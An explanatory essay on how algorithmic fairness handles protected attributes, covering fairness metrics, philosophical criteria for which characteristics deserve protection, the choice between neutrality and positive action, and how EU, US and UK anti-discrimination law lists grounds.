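# Protected Attributes in Algorithmic Decisions: Which Characteristics Count, and Whether to Ignore Them or Compensate for Them

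## Three value judgements behind an automated decision

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, ethnicity or religion, that a society has decided must not count against people in a given kind of decision. Computer scientists adopted the idea from anti-discrimination law when banks, employers and courts began to rely on statistical models to judge people. Methods in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies whether such models treat people fairly, usually start from a list of protected attributes and measure or reduce differences between the groups these attributes define.

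Someone has to decide which attributes are protected, and whether the system should ignore them or use them to favour the people who have them. Both questions are normative, meaning that they concern what people ought to do or value, not what is the case. In *What is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2025) argue that machine learning can implement the answers but cannot provide them. They treat both questions as part of a general account of fair treatment, which a bank loan can illustrate.

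### From a prediction to a decision

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan. The bank has records of past borrowers' incomes and debts, and whether each borrower repaid. A machine-learning model finds patterns in these records and turns the applicant's details into a prediction, say 0.82, which means that about 82 of 100 people with such details repay. Because the prediction is about frequencies, a default by this one applicant would not show it to be wrong.

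The decision is what the bank then does. It can approve the loan, refuse it, charge more interest or ask for a guarantor, and her 0.82 probability of repaying does not by itself determine which. The simplest way to turn the probability into a decision is to set a cut-off. If the bank gains an amount G from a repaid loan and loses L on a default, then at repayment probability p it expects to make pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(L + G). A commercial bank that gains 1,000 or loses 9,000 should therefore lend only above 0.9, so it refuses her the loan. A public development bank might count the loan's benefit to her as part of the gain and put G at 3,000. Its cut-off falls to 0.75, so it approves the loan, even though both banks give her the same probability of repaying.

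A human loan officer can weigh these gains and losses without saying so, but *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) points out that the designer of an automated system has to write down how a prediction becomes an action, and that any such policy, even a bare threshold, weighs some consequences against others. The score also doesn't determine whether a person is treated better or worse. De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-centric fairness*, pair credit scores with churn scores, which estimate how likely a customer is to leave a company. An applicant with a poor credit score is refused a loan, whereas a customer who looks likely to leave may get a special offer to stay.

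### Equal in what respect?

To explain what would make the bank's decision fair, Bothmann and colleagues start from Aristotle's rule in *Politics* that justice is equality for those who are equal and inequality for those who are unequal. Aristotle saw that people can accept this rule and still disagree about how to apply it. The oligarchs of his day thought that men unequal in wealth were unequal altogether and should have unequal power, while the democrats thought that men equal in free birth were equal altogether. He used flutes to show how to settle such disputes. The best flute should go to the best player, not the best-born one, because good birth does not improve anyone's playing. On this view, the respect in which people must be equal depends on what is being distributed.

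The rule "treat like cases alike" is empty until someone says in which respect the cases must be alike. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, shows this. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The tool's defenders answered that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both findings were correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that the rule supports either side. Critics can say that people with the same outcome should have received the same score, while defenders can say that a score should predict the same outcome for everyone who receives it.

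The second half of the rule, that unequals should get unequal treatment, can be doubted more directly. Airport security scans everyone's bag although passengers differ in the risk they pose, and many people consider this fair precisely because everyone is treated the same. A defender of Aristotle can reply that the passengers are equal in the relevant respect, as passengers. That seems right, but the same reply could justify any practice if one is free to choose the relevant respect afterwards. The relevant respect therefore has to be chosen openly and in advance.

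### Worthiness, protected attributes and the treatment function

Bothmann and colleagues write the rule as a formula. Each person has a worthiness w, the measure by which two people count as equal for the task at hand. (The word carries no judgement of anyone's value as a human being.) A treatment function s turns worthiness into a treatment t:

t = s(w)

Two people with the same w then get the same t, however much they differ otherwise. To use the formula, someone must answer three normative questions:

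1. What is worthiness, w, for this task?
2. Which attributes are protected?
3. What is the treatment function, s?

For income tax, the obvious choice of w is income, which makes two people who each earn 40,000 equals. If one of them supports three children, a legislature could just as reasonably treat them as unequal and divide income by household size. People also disagree about which attributes to protect. Few today would let religion alter a tax bill, but some see marriage as a private matter that should make no difference, while others see a couple as one economic unit and would tax it as one.

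Even if income is w and nobody disputes the list, s remains open. A flat tax of 20% takes 4,000 from someone who earns 20,000 and 20,000 from someone who earns 100,000. A tax of 30% on everything above the first 10,000 takes 3,000 and 27,000. Both taxes treat equal earners equally. Whether the flat tax treats unequal earners unequally depends on whether the treatment is the amount, which differs, or the rate, which is the same. A legislature therefore also has to define t.

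A loan decision leaves as much room for judgement. A commercial bank will take the probability of repayment as w. A charity that lends to poor farmers may care more about how much each applicant would gain, and so rank the same applicants differently. Sex and ethnicity are on most lists of protected attributes for credit, but age is harder to classify. A bank that hesitates to give a 75-year-old a thirty-year mortgage may be making a sensible forecast or penalising her for something that ought not to count, and the forecast can be accurate in both cases. The treatment function could be a cut-off, at 0.9 or 0.75, or an interest rate that rises as w falls. A cut-off at 0.9 is crude by Aristotle's standard, since it treats an applicant at 0.91 the same as one at 0.99 but very differently from one at 0.89. An interest rate follows w more closely, but the poorest applicants are likely to pay the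 highest rates.

Contrary to common ways of talking about fair algorithms, the formula allows a decision to be unfair without involving a protected attribute. Suppose two men of the same age and background both have a true repayment probability of 0.92, but a model puts one at 0.93 and the other at 0.86. With a cut-off of 0.9, the bank treats equals unequally, though no group is disadvantaged. A more accurate model would remove this unfairness, whereas many writers present accuracy as something one must give up to get fairness. Bothmann and colleagues conclude that good prediction is necessary for fair treatment. But this holds only for accuracy about the w that someone has chosen. Even a perfect forecast of repayment would not address the objection of a farmer who thinks loans should depend on need.

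Protected attributes complicate the target further. *Privilege Scores* (2025), which builds on the same framework under the name "task-specific merit", defines w as a person's actual probability of the outcome when no attribute is protected. When one is, w is the probability the person would have in a fictitious world where that attribute had no causal effect. There are two broad reasons to use this fictitious world, depending on what a society wants its list of protected attributes to achieve.

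PA-neutrality requires that a comparison of two people not rest on a protected attribute. A stronger reading also excludes the attribute's effects, so a woman whose employer underpays her because of her sex would not lose a loan over the missing income.

PA-focus means deliberately using a protected attribute to favour the people who have it. Americans usually call this affirmative action and Europeans positive action. For example, a bank might approve women with scores above 0.85 but men only with scores above 0.9, in order to bring more women into business.

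Both terms come from *What Is Fairness?*, a 2022 preprint by Bothmann, Peters and Bischl that appeared in the proceedings of a European workshop on algorithmic fairness in 2025. "PA" stands for protected attribute.

### The statistical vocabulary

Most of the debate about these two positions uses a few measures that compare groups. The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 80 people in A and 50 in B would repay. In both groups, the bank's model approves 90% of those who would repay and mistakenly approves 20% of those who would default.

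| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay (the base rate, in %) | 80 | 50 |
| Approved, and would repay | 72 | 45 |
| Approved, but would default | 4 | 10 |
| Share of applicants approved | 76% | 55% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 95% | 82% |

This model satisfies equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. In each group, it approves 20% of the people who would default (the false positive rate) and refuses 10% of those who would repay (the false negative rate).

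It fails demographic parity, which requires that each group get the good outcome at the same rate. Here the rates are 76% and 55%. To approve 76 people in group B, the bank would have to lend to at least 26 who will default, because only 50 will repay. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, calls the measure blunt for this sort of reason. For example, he writes, if men reoffend more often than women, a system that equalised the two groups' results could keep women in prison longer even though they are less likely to reoffend.

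The model also fails predictive parity, which requires approved applicants to be equally likely to repay in both groups (95% do in one and 82% in the other). Calibration applies the same idea to scores on a scale. In each group, 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 should repay, and likewise for every other score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Hedden thinks calibration within groups is the only such measure that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be different evidence about different people. Lily Hu objects that an imperfect model may be calibrated for men and women, or for black and white people, but never for every group its subjects belong to. If she is right, even using calibration requires deciding which groups matter.

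Better engineering cannot remove these conflicts unless it achieves perfect prediction. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect model can satisfy both measures in the COMPAS dispute only in very unusual circumstances. Black and white defendants had different recorded rates of reoffending, so each side could cite a measure that was incompatible with the other's.

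### Proxies, causes and the law

COMPAS does not take race as an input. Its results can still differ by race because of proxies, which are features that carry information about a protected attribute, as a postcode often does about ethnicity. Deleting the attribute from the data leaves the proxies in place. Deleting the proxies too is seldom practical, because many of the features that help predict loan repayment, such as income, also correlate with sex or ethnicity.

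To show influence as well as correlation, researchers draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one feature to another means that the first influences the second. For the loan, the graph might include the path sex → occupation → income → repayment, in which sex affects repayment indirectly, through occupation and income. An arrow straight from sex to repayment would represent a direct effect. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which features the graph includes. If someone adds a feature that explains part of a direct effect, that part becomes indirect.

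Lawyers use "direct" and "indirect" differently. Direct discrimination, roughly what US law calls disparate treatment, means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination, roughly disparate impact in US law, occurs when a rule that does not mention the attribute puts people who have it at a particular disadvantage and the decision-maker cannot justify the rule. Binns notes that some computer scientists also use "disparate impact" to mean demographic parity, which only compares rates and does not take justification into account.

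The causal distinction between direct and indirect effects does not always match the legal distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Suppose women in some country repay loans less often solely because employers pay them less, and a bank's model treats being female as a mark against the applicant. Sex then affects repayment only indirectly, through pay, but the bank discriminates directly because it uses sex itself in the decision.

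## Reasons for protecting a characteristic

Few people would object if a bank refused a woman a loan because of her debts, but many would object if it refused her because of her sex, even though both may help predict whether she will repay. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several criteria to explain why sex should be a protected attribute and debt should not. Some concern the characteristic itself, such as whether a person can change it, and others concern how a society treats the people who have it.

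*Grounding Unlawful Discrimination* (Foran, 2022) distinguishes the reasons for listing a characteristic as protected from the reasons a particular act of discrimination is wrong. For example, a legislature might list race because nobody chooses it, but forbid employers to discriminate by race mainly because such discrimination keeps ethnic minorities poor. Several of the theories below began as explanations of why certain acts are wrong, so they need some adaptation before they can determine which characteristics to protect.

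### Immutability

A characteristic is immutable in the strict sense if people did not choose it and cannot change it. Hellman, in *Discrimination and Social Meaning*, shows the appeal of this criterion by comparing race with passing the bar exam. A law graduate has considerable control over whether she passes and none over her race. An applicant denied a loan because of her debts can pay them off and apply again, but one denied because of her ancestry cannot change it. In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), US Supreme Court justices gave the immutability of sex as one reason for examining sex discrimination more closely.

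As an argument about what belongs on a list, the idea runs as follows:

1. It is unfair to disadvantage people for a characteristic that they did not choose and cannot change.
2. It is fair to disadvantage people for a characteristic that they chose or could change.
3. A list of protected attributes should contain exactly those characteristics that it is unfair to hold against people.
4. Therefore, the list should contain exactly the immutable characteristics.

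The argument is valid, but each of its three premises has a counterexample.

Native talent is the usual counterexample to premise 1. Music schools select for talent and universities for intelligence, and Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, observe that our societies regard this as perfectly reasonable. Few people think it unfair that airlines refuse to hire blind pilots. One could reply that talent is relevant to a music school, and that penalising unchosen characteristics is unfair only when they are irrelevant. That is plausible, but then the unfairness depends on relevance rather than on lack of choice. A more radical reply is that rewarding native talent is unfair too, and that societies tolerate it because they want good orchestras. If so, the list of protected characteristics would have to be enormous, since upbringing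 and natural ability affect almost everything a bank could use to predict repayment.

Religion is the counterexample to premise 2, because people can convert, and many do, yet most lists include it. Some American courts have therefore revised the criterion to count a characteristic as immutable if it is so central to a person's identity that nobody should have to give it up. Jessica Clarke challenges this "new immutability" in *Against Immutability* (2015). As Foran reports it, she objects that the revised criterion protects only choices that people already find morally acceptable. Foran adds that the revised criterion is circular, because one must know which characteristics deserve protection before one can say which ones people should not have to change. Asking what matters most to the person does not help either, because some people care more about their football club or star sign than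 about their ethnicity.

Characteristics also do not divide sharply into chosen and unchosen ones. As Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain, European human rights law protects the holding of a belief almost absolutely, but courts weigh its expression, such as wearing a headscarf at work, against other interests. Religion includes both convictions that people can hardly help having and practices that they could more easily give up. Disability similarly includes both deafness from birth and the loss of a leg in a climbing accident, where the person chose to take a risk.

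Premise 3 is the least discussed, but it also seems doubtful. An employer who rejects everyone with green eyes treats them unfairly. That doesn't mean eye colour must be on the list, because the rejected applicants can apply to other employers, who are unlikely to reject them for the same reason. A list may be meant for unfairness that people cannot escape by going elsewhere.

### Relevance and prejudice

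On another view, a characteristic deserves protection in a given kind of decision if it is irrelevant to the purpose of that decision. Aristotle reasoned this way when he argued that the best flutes should go to the best players, regardless of birth or beauty. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius think that most non-discrimination law implicitly rests on this idea. If jobs and loans should be given on rational grounds, irrelevant characteristics should not count.

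But people make many arbitrary decisions that few people would call discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* mentions an employer who picks between applicants by flipping a coin, and one who hires only relatives. More importantly, a characteristic can be relevant and still deserve protection. If a restaurant's customers are racist, its owner may lose money by hiring black waiters, which makes race relevant to his profits. Most people would still think it wrong of him to reject black applicants.

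In automated decisions, a ban on using irrelevant characteristics would change little, because a well-trained model already gives little weight to features that do not help it predict. Protection makes a difference when the characteristic is informative. A characteristic passes Foran's test for protection if using it would generally be wrong even when the decision-maker has a good practical reason to do so. A fire service may reject weak applicants if the work requires strength, so strength fails the test. Race passes, because it is still wrong for the restaurant owner to reject black applicants when there is a financial reason to do so.

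According to Foran, race is morally irrelevant because it gives nobody a reason to count one person's interests for less than another's, even when it affects profits. A director who casts a black actor as a black character does not treat white actors as inferior, but a restaurant owner who rejects black applicants to please racist customers puts that racism and his own profits above the applicants' dignity. Disability is usually morally irrelevant too, but it ought to affect a decision in more situations, such as when a blind person applies to be a pilot. Foran thinks this is why legal systems tend to allow a general justification for disability discrimination but only narrow exceptions for race and sex.

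However, moral irrelevance cannot be the only reason to protect a characteristic, since being born on a Tuesday is also morally irrelevant. Gardner argues in *Discrimination* that a decision-maker may have valid reasons that it should not act on, and that choosing which reasons to exclude is a social and legal decision. If he is right, studying a characteristic alone cannot settle whether it should be protected.

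One possible criterion is prejudice: a characteristic deserves protection if decision-makers commonly respond to it with hostility or overbroad generalisations. Being born on a Tuesday would not qualify, because decision-makers are not commonly prejudiced about it. Widespread prejudice is also a reason for the law to intervene, because its victims face it from one employer after another.

It is not enough on its own, though. Many people despise murderers and adulterers, but hardly anyone would add them to the list, so we still have to consider moral relevance. Stereotypes can also benefit people. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson imagines an orchestra director who hears a poor audition by Sally, a girl of East Asian descent, and selects her anyway because he assumes she must be a dedicated musician who had a bad day. Eidelson thinks the director wrongs Sally by failing to treat her as an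 individual, but the director does not treat her as inferior.

Calling a generalisation "overbroad" implies that it is mistaken, so the objection is harder to apply to automated decisions, which can rely on accurate generalisations. For example, a car insurer may charge young men more because they do have more accidents. Someone who objects to the higher premium needs a reason other than prejudice.

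### Power and history

Another criterion is vulnerability, particularly a lack of political power. On this view, a characteristic deserves protection if the people who have it are likely to be shut out of the political process and so cannot use it to defend themselves. Voters can vote out politicians who make a rule that burdens everyone, but most voters lose nothing by keeping a rule that burdens only a small and unpopular group.

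Women are the obvious counterexample to the criterion of political powerlessness, as they make up about half the electorate in most democracies. A defender could adopt the philosopher Sophia Moreau's broader idea of power, in which a subordinate group has less political authority than others and also less ability to get people to take its complaints seriously. Women could lack that second kind of power even where they are a majority of voters. Children are a harder case because they have no vote, yet most people think that many rules should treat them differently from adults. The criterion also has a practical weakness, because legislatures write the lists of protected characteristics and the groups with the least influence are the least likely to get onto them.

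A history of exclusion is easier to establish. By this criterion, a characteristic qualifies if laws or customs long kept people out of schools, jobs, property or public office because of it. The best argument for the criterion is that the effects of exclusion persist. If banks refused for decades to lend in a neighbourhood, its residents probably have fewer assets today, and a bank that now turns them down for lack of assets adds to the earlier injustice. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

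Even so, some characteristics with little history of exclusion seem to deserve protection. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, adopted in 2000, lists genetic features, although genetic testing was not yet cheap. The drafters could reasonably want to prevent a form of exclusion before it became common. Conversely, teachers in many countries used to force left-handed children to write with their right hands, but hardly anyone now wants handedness to be a protected characteristic. History therefore seems to matter mainly as evidence of disadvantages that people still face or could face again.

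### Salience, insult and freedom

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's criterion is social salience. A group is socially salient if being seen as a member of it affects how people interact across a wide range of social contexts. A person's sex affects how others treat her at work, in shops, in politics and on the street. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on discrimination gives toenail length as an example of a characteristic that is not socially salient. How salient a characteristic is depends on how much it matters and in how many contexts, and Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that the boundary is fuzzy.

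He also accepts that refusing to hire people with green eyes may be as bad as refusing to hire women, but he doesn't count the green-eyes case as discrimination, partly because such unusual preferences rarely do their victims serious harm. Foran finds these claims hard to reconcile, since losing a job over one's hair colour can be a serious harm. But the criterion is easier to defend as a guide to which characteristics belong on a protected list. An eccentric employer may harm a green-eyed applicant as much as a sexist one harms a woman, but only the woman is likely to meet the same treatment repeatedly.

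Salience is still too broad a criterion, because being a convicted murderer affects a person's dealings with almost everyone. Foran therefore proposes two conditions that are jointly sufficient. The characteristic must be generally morally irrelevant, and it must be salient in that it commonly attracts attitudes that treat some people as worth less than others. Whether a characteristic qualifies can vary by place. Support for a football team would not normally qualify, but Foran makes an exception for Glasgow, where it does attract such attitudes.

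Hellman judges a decision by what it expresses. In her view, sorting people by a characteristic is wrong if it demeans them, meaning that it marks them as lesser and is done by someone with power over them. Separating pupils by surname at a school assembly is harmless, but separating them by race is not. On this view, a "men only" sign demeans women on a courthouse door but not on a bathroom door. Hellman's theory explains better than any of the criteria above why using the same characteristic may be acceptable in one decision but not in another.

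Moreau doubts that demeaning someone requires power over them. A male student who excludes a woman from a study group because of her sex can demean her even though they are equals. Eidelson's deeper objection is that an insulting meaning may not matter in itself. If a tourist innocently uses a word that is a slur in the local language, and nobody is hurt, it is unclear that he has wronged anyone. Credit scoring also raises a problem for Hellman's view, because a model may lower a woman's score because of her sex without anyone noticing or taking offence. Hellman could answer that meaning depends on the best interpretation of an act, not on whether anyone feels insulted. But people would then have to agree on how best to interpret a number inside a model.

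In Moreau's own theory, discrimination can keep a group in a subordinate position, deny people the basic goods they need to take part in society as equals, or deny them what she calls deliberative freedom. She defines this as the freedom to decide how to live without weighing the burdens of certain traits, or of what others assume about people who have them, and without having to keep those traits constantly in mind. A gay couple who must wonder whether each baker, landlord or hotel will turn them away lack this freedom even if they always find another that will accept them. A list based on deliberative freedom would protect characteristics that people should be able to forget about when they make plans. This criterion suits religion well because it applies whether or not the believer could convert.

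The weakness of appealing to deliberative freedom is that people often have to take their own characteristics into account, and often nothing is wrong with that. *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, a response to Moreau's book, makes this objection. A convicted fraudster who wants to work in a bank, for example, will always have to think about his record. Moreau agrees that people do not always have a right to this freedom. In her view, they are more likely to have one when the burden comes from other people's assumptions about them, and they have none when exercising the freedom would unduly harm others, as it would in the fraudster's case. Critics suspect that the right actually depends on belonging to a subordinate group, in which case deliberative freedom would not be a separate criterion.

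### Khaitan's two-part test

Tarunabh Khaitan combines several of these ideas. In *A Theory of Discrimination Law* (2015), he argues that the point of this area of law is to remove "abiding, pervasive, and substantial" disadvantages that some groups suffer relative to others. A characteristic qualifies for protection if it meets two conditions:

1. It divides people into groups, at least one of which is significantly more likely than another to suffer disadvantage of this kind.
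2. It is either immutable, at least in effect, or a valuable choice that people should be free to make.

The test handles most of the earlier counterexamples. Eye colour fails the first condition, since no eye colour brings lasting disadvantage. Convicted murderers may well face lasting disadvantage, but murder is not a valuable choice. Religion passes because people should be free to choose it.

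Low intelligence is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it as a counterexample to theories that rely on group disadvantage, because it is associated with poverty, yet universities are allowed to select for intelligence. If intelligence is largely innate, it also meets Khaitan's second condition. He could reply that intelligence is a legitimate reason for some people to do better than others, but then protection would again depend on whether the characteristic is relevant. The idea of a valuable choice is also open to Clarke's objection to the new immutability, since someone has to judge which choices are valuable.

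### Eight cases

The table applies each criterion to eight characteristics, for decisions about loans and jobs in a Western country today. "Partly" means the criterion holds only for some people or decisions, or that the answer is in dispute. Many entries are open to argument.

| Criterion | Sex | Religion | Age | Disability | Poverty | Obesity | Eye colour | Born on a Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
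| Strict immutability | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Irrelevance to merit | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Prejudice and stereotype | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Political powerlessness | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| History of exclusion | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
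| Social salience | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Demeaning meaning | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Lost deliberative freedom | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Khaitan's test | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |

Immutability and irrelevance do not depend on a characteristic's social setting. These criteria therefore do not distinguish sex from eye colour, and they are the only ones that would protect people born on a Tuesday. The other criteria do distinguish sex from eye colour, but their results hold only for a particular society at a particular time. If lenders everywhere began to distrust people born on a Tuesday, being born on that day would eventually meet those criteria too.

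The criteria for protecting a characteristic conflict most clearly over poverty. The poor have little political power, and until the twentieth century many countries denied them the vote. But lenders have an obvious reason to care about income. If a society protected poverty in credit decisions, banks could no longer use income to measure creditworthiness, so adding poverty to the list of protected characteristics would also change the standard by which applicants count as equals. *The Poverty Discrimination Puzzle* (Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen) examines an argument that starts from the ban on paradigm cases such as race discrimination and concludes that states should prohibit both direct and indirect socioeconomic discrimination. A ban on indirect discrimination would have far-reaching effects in banking, because almost any credit test puts poor applicants at a disadvantage.

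Age is a difficult case because everyone who lives long enough is young and then old. A rule that favours the young could therefore treat everyone the same over a whole life, which a rule that favours men could not do. But equal treatment over a lifetime does little to help a 75-year-old who wants a mortgage now, particularly if banks treated older people better when she was young.

The dispute over whether to protect obesity is partly about facts. People disagree about how far anyone can control their weight, and Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that it is still debated whether overbroad stereotypes exist about obese people, as well as about people with low incomes or little education.

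Counting the criteria on each side would be the wrong way to settle such cases. Prejudice, exclusion and salience tend to occur together, so counting them separately would give the same facts extra weight. The criteria also serve different aims. Someone who wants to stop people from suffering for what they cannot help has little reason to give way to someone who wants to narrow the gaps between groups, even if more criteria favour the second aim.

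### Protecting sex or protecting women

Khaitan distinguishes a universal ground of protection, such as sex, which applies to everyone, from the particular forms it takes, such as being a woman. Nearly all legal systems protect the universal ground, so a man can also complain of sex discrimination. The American law on age discrimination in employment is an exception. It protects only workers over 40, so a 30-year-old who loses a job to someone older has no claim under it.

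In the earlier example, a bank approves women with scores above 0.85 and men only with scores above 0.9. It refuses a loan to a man who scores 0.87 but would give one to a woman with the same score. He has a complaint if the law protects sex, but not if it protects only women.

Neutrality is symmetrical between groups. A neutral rule treats an equally worthy man and woman the same way, so swapping the words "man" and "woman" does not change the rule. This is true even of the strong reading, which also removes the effects of sex. Women may gain more from that reading in a country that underpays them, but a man whose sex had lowered his income would have the same claim. Compensation lacks this symmetry, because swapping the words in the bank's preference policy would make it favour men.

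A society that wants to compensate therefore has to decide which groups to favour. Listing sex as a protected characteristic does not settle whether to favour women or men, but the reasons for listing it may. Immutability and irrelevance apply equally to both, as does social salience, since being a man also affects how others treat a person. Khaitan's concern with group disadvantage supports favouring women in particular, as do arguments from political powerlessness and a history of exclusion. Two people who agree that sex belongs on the list can therefore disagree about PA-focus if they have different reasons for listing it.

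Existing law is symmetrical in that it protects men as well as women, and white people as well as ethnic minorities. Foran argues against Khaitan that this would be hard to explain if the law aimed only to close the gaps between groups, because protecting men and white people makes quotas and other forms of preference harder to introduce, which slows the closing of the gaps. Khaitan answers that the law needs to be seen to be even-handed. Foran's own explanation is that the law lists a characteristic because of attitudes towards minorities, but protects everyone because discrimination based on that characteristic is disrespectful whoever it targets. Discrimination against Christians in a mostly Christian country may do less damage than discrimination against Muslims, but it is disrespectful too. Foran's account fits existing law better, but this is weak evidence about what the law should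 be, since a supporter of Khaitan's aim could conclude that the law should be less symmetrical.

### Are protected attributes interchangeable?

Papers on fair machine learning often begin by letting A stand for a protected attribute, "e.g., race or gender", with A = 1 for the privileged group and other values for the unprivileged. This notation mixes the two ideas just described, because A stands for an attribute, but someone has to decide which group is privileged before assigning its values. For religion, the privileged group can differ between countries, because a minority faith in one may be the majority faith in another.

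Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, also criticises the notation because researchers who leave A open tend to assume that a method designed for race will work for gender, age or disability. She argues that anyone who transfers a method from one attribute to another should justify doing so, but she doesn't claim that every attribute needs its own methods. Comparing wages, for instance, works for many groups, and doing so for disabled people can draw attention to a group that researchers often overlook.

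Some of Wang's best examples come from tests of bias in language models. One prominent benchmark applies each of 16 stereotypes, such as that women should not work in science and engineering, to every group. It therefore counts "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, though this is closer to the opposite of one. Another evaluation sorts people into age groups from 20 to 100 and reports discrimination against those over 60. Wang points out that American employment law offers a better-grounded boundary at 40. The same evaluation covers decisions as different as approving a loan and going on a date, though few people think it wrong to consider someone's sex when choosing whom to date.

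Measures from social science can fail in the same way. The Bogardus social distance scale, introduced in 1925, asks people, for example, whether they would marry a member of another group. A refusal may reveal racial prejudice, but a heterosexual man who would gladly marry a woman can still be sexist. Wang relates this to a broader difference, that men and women usually live together while people of different races often live apart.

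Attributes also differ in ways that affect the data. Age changes predictably, gender can change unpredictably, and a person's recorded race may depend on who is asking and where. Sorting Americans only into black and white leaves out about 11% of the population, by Wang's figures, while sorting them into men and women leaves out 1–2%. It can make sense to count someone with a black and a white parent in both groups, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman may be harmful.

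These examples show that careless transfers can produce absurd results, but not how often they do. Wang also cites other researchers' studies of hate speech detection, in which systems designed for a particular attribute or group did better than generic ones. One of these studies found that the language of hateful posts depends more on which attribute they target than on whether the targeted group is dominant or marginalised. Another study Wang cites compared 19 methods for keeping a model accurate when it is used on people who differ from those in its training data. The results were inconsistent across attributes, so a method that worked for race might not work for gender. They were also inconsistent across datasets, which suggests that the attribute is only one of the factors that matter.

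Wang illustrates the alternative with a hypothetical chatbot that teaches algebra. She would check that it treats boys and girls alike, but identical treatment may not be best for race, since there is evidence that students benefit from word problems that suit their culture and language. For age, the chatbot should keep its content suitable for teenagers without talking down to adult learners. She considers learning ability the most relevant characteristic and sees little reason to test for marital status. If she is right, designers have to decide for each system which characteristics to test and how to test each one.

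## Legal lists, and groups that only an algorithm can see

Designers of hiring or lending systems cannot freely choose which attributes to protect, because legislatures and courts have already chosen some. Some legal lists are fixed, while courts can add to others. This difference matters most to people disadvantaged by something no legislator thought of, such as their web browser or house number.

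### Open, closed and semi-closed lists

Lawyers call a protected attribute a "ground" of discrimination. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius classify European laws by their grounds and exemptions. An exemption is a reason that makes it lawful to treat people unequally on a protected ground.

An open law, such as Article 20 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, names no grounds. Article 20 provides only that everyone is equal before the law. In principle, someone could use it to challenge a rule based on the type of car she drives as well as one based on her ethnicity. The court would ask whether there was a good reason for the rule.

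A closed law names all its grounds. The EU's equality directives, which member states must write into their own law, are closed. The Employment Equality Directive covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, the Racial Equality Directive covers racial or ethnic origin, and two others cover sex. If an employer rejects an applicant because of her postcode, she has no claim under any of them unless she can link the postcode to a listed ground. The grounds covered also depend on the kind of decision. The directives forbid a bank from refusing a loan because of the applicant's sex or ethnicity, but they cover religion only in employment, so an applicant refused a loan for being a Muslim has to rely on national law.

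A semi-closed list gives examples of protected grounds. Article 21 of the Charter bans discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race or age, and Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights ends its list with "or other status". Courts can therefore add grounds, but the examples limit which ones. The European Court of Human Rights interprets "other status" in the light of the listed grounds, so the phrase does not cover every basis for treating people differently.

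Exemptions vary in the same way. Under the Racial Equality Directive, an employer may use ethnicity directly only if the job genuinely requires it or as part of a measure to make up for past disadvantage. An employer can justify indirect discrimination by any legitimate aim if the means are appropriate and necessary. For age, the Employment Equality Directive allows a legitimate aim to justify direct discrimination too, and gives examples of treatment that may be justified, such as a maximum age for recruitment.

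| Law | Grounds | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| EU Charter, Article 20 | Open | Open |
| EU Charter, Article 21 | Semi-closed | Open |
| European Convention, Article 14 | Semi-closed | Open |
| EU directives, indirect discrimination | Closed | Open |
| Employment Equality Directive, age | Closed | Semi-closed |
| EU directives, other direct discrimination | Closed | Closed |

The exemptions can matter as much as the grounds. An employer who openly rejects Muslims can use only the few defences in the directive, while one who bans all headgear may keep out many of the same people but can defend the ban by citing safety, hygiene or the company's neutral image. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* that some algorithmic discrimination through proxies is neither direct nor indirect discrimination. If they are right, it is unclear which exemptions should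 apply.

### American, British and German lists

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 has a closed list of protected attributes for employment: race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. An employer may use religion, sex or national origin where the job genuinely requires it, but the statute contains no such exemption for race or colour. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which governs loans, also lists marital status, age and income from public assistance, so a US lender may not turn someone down merely because she lives on welfare payments.

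Judges can still change what a closed list covers. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex under Title VII, although Congress had not added sexual orientation or gender identity to the statute's list.

The UK's Equality Act 2010 lists nine protected characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. As in EU law, an employer can justify direct discrimination based on age more easily than direct discrimination based on race.

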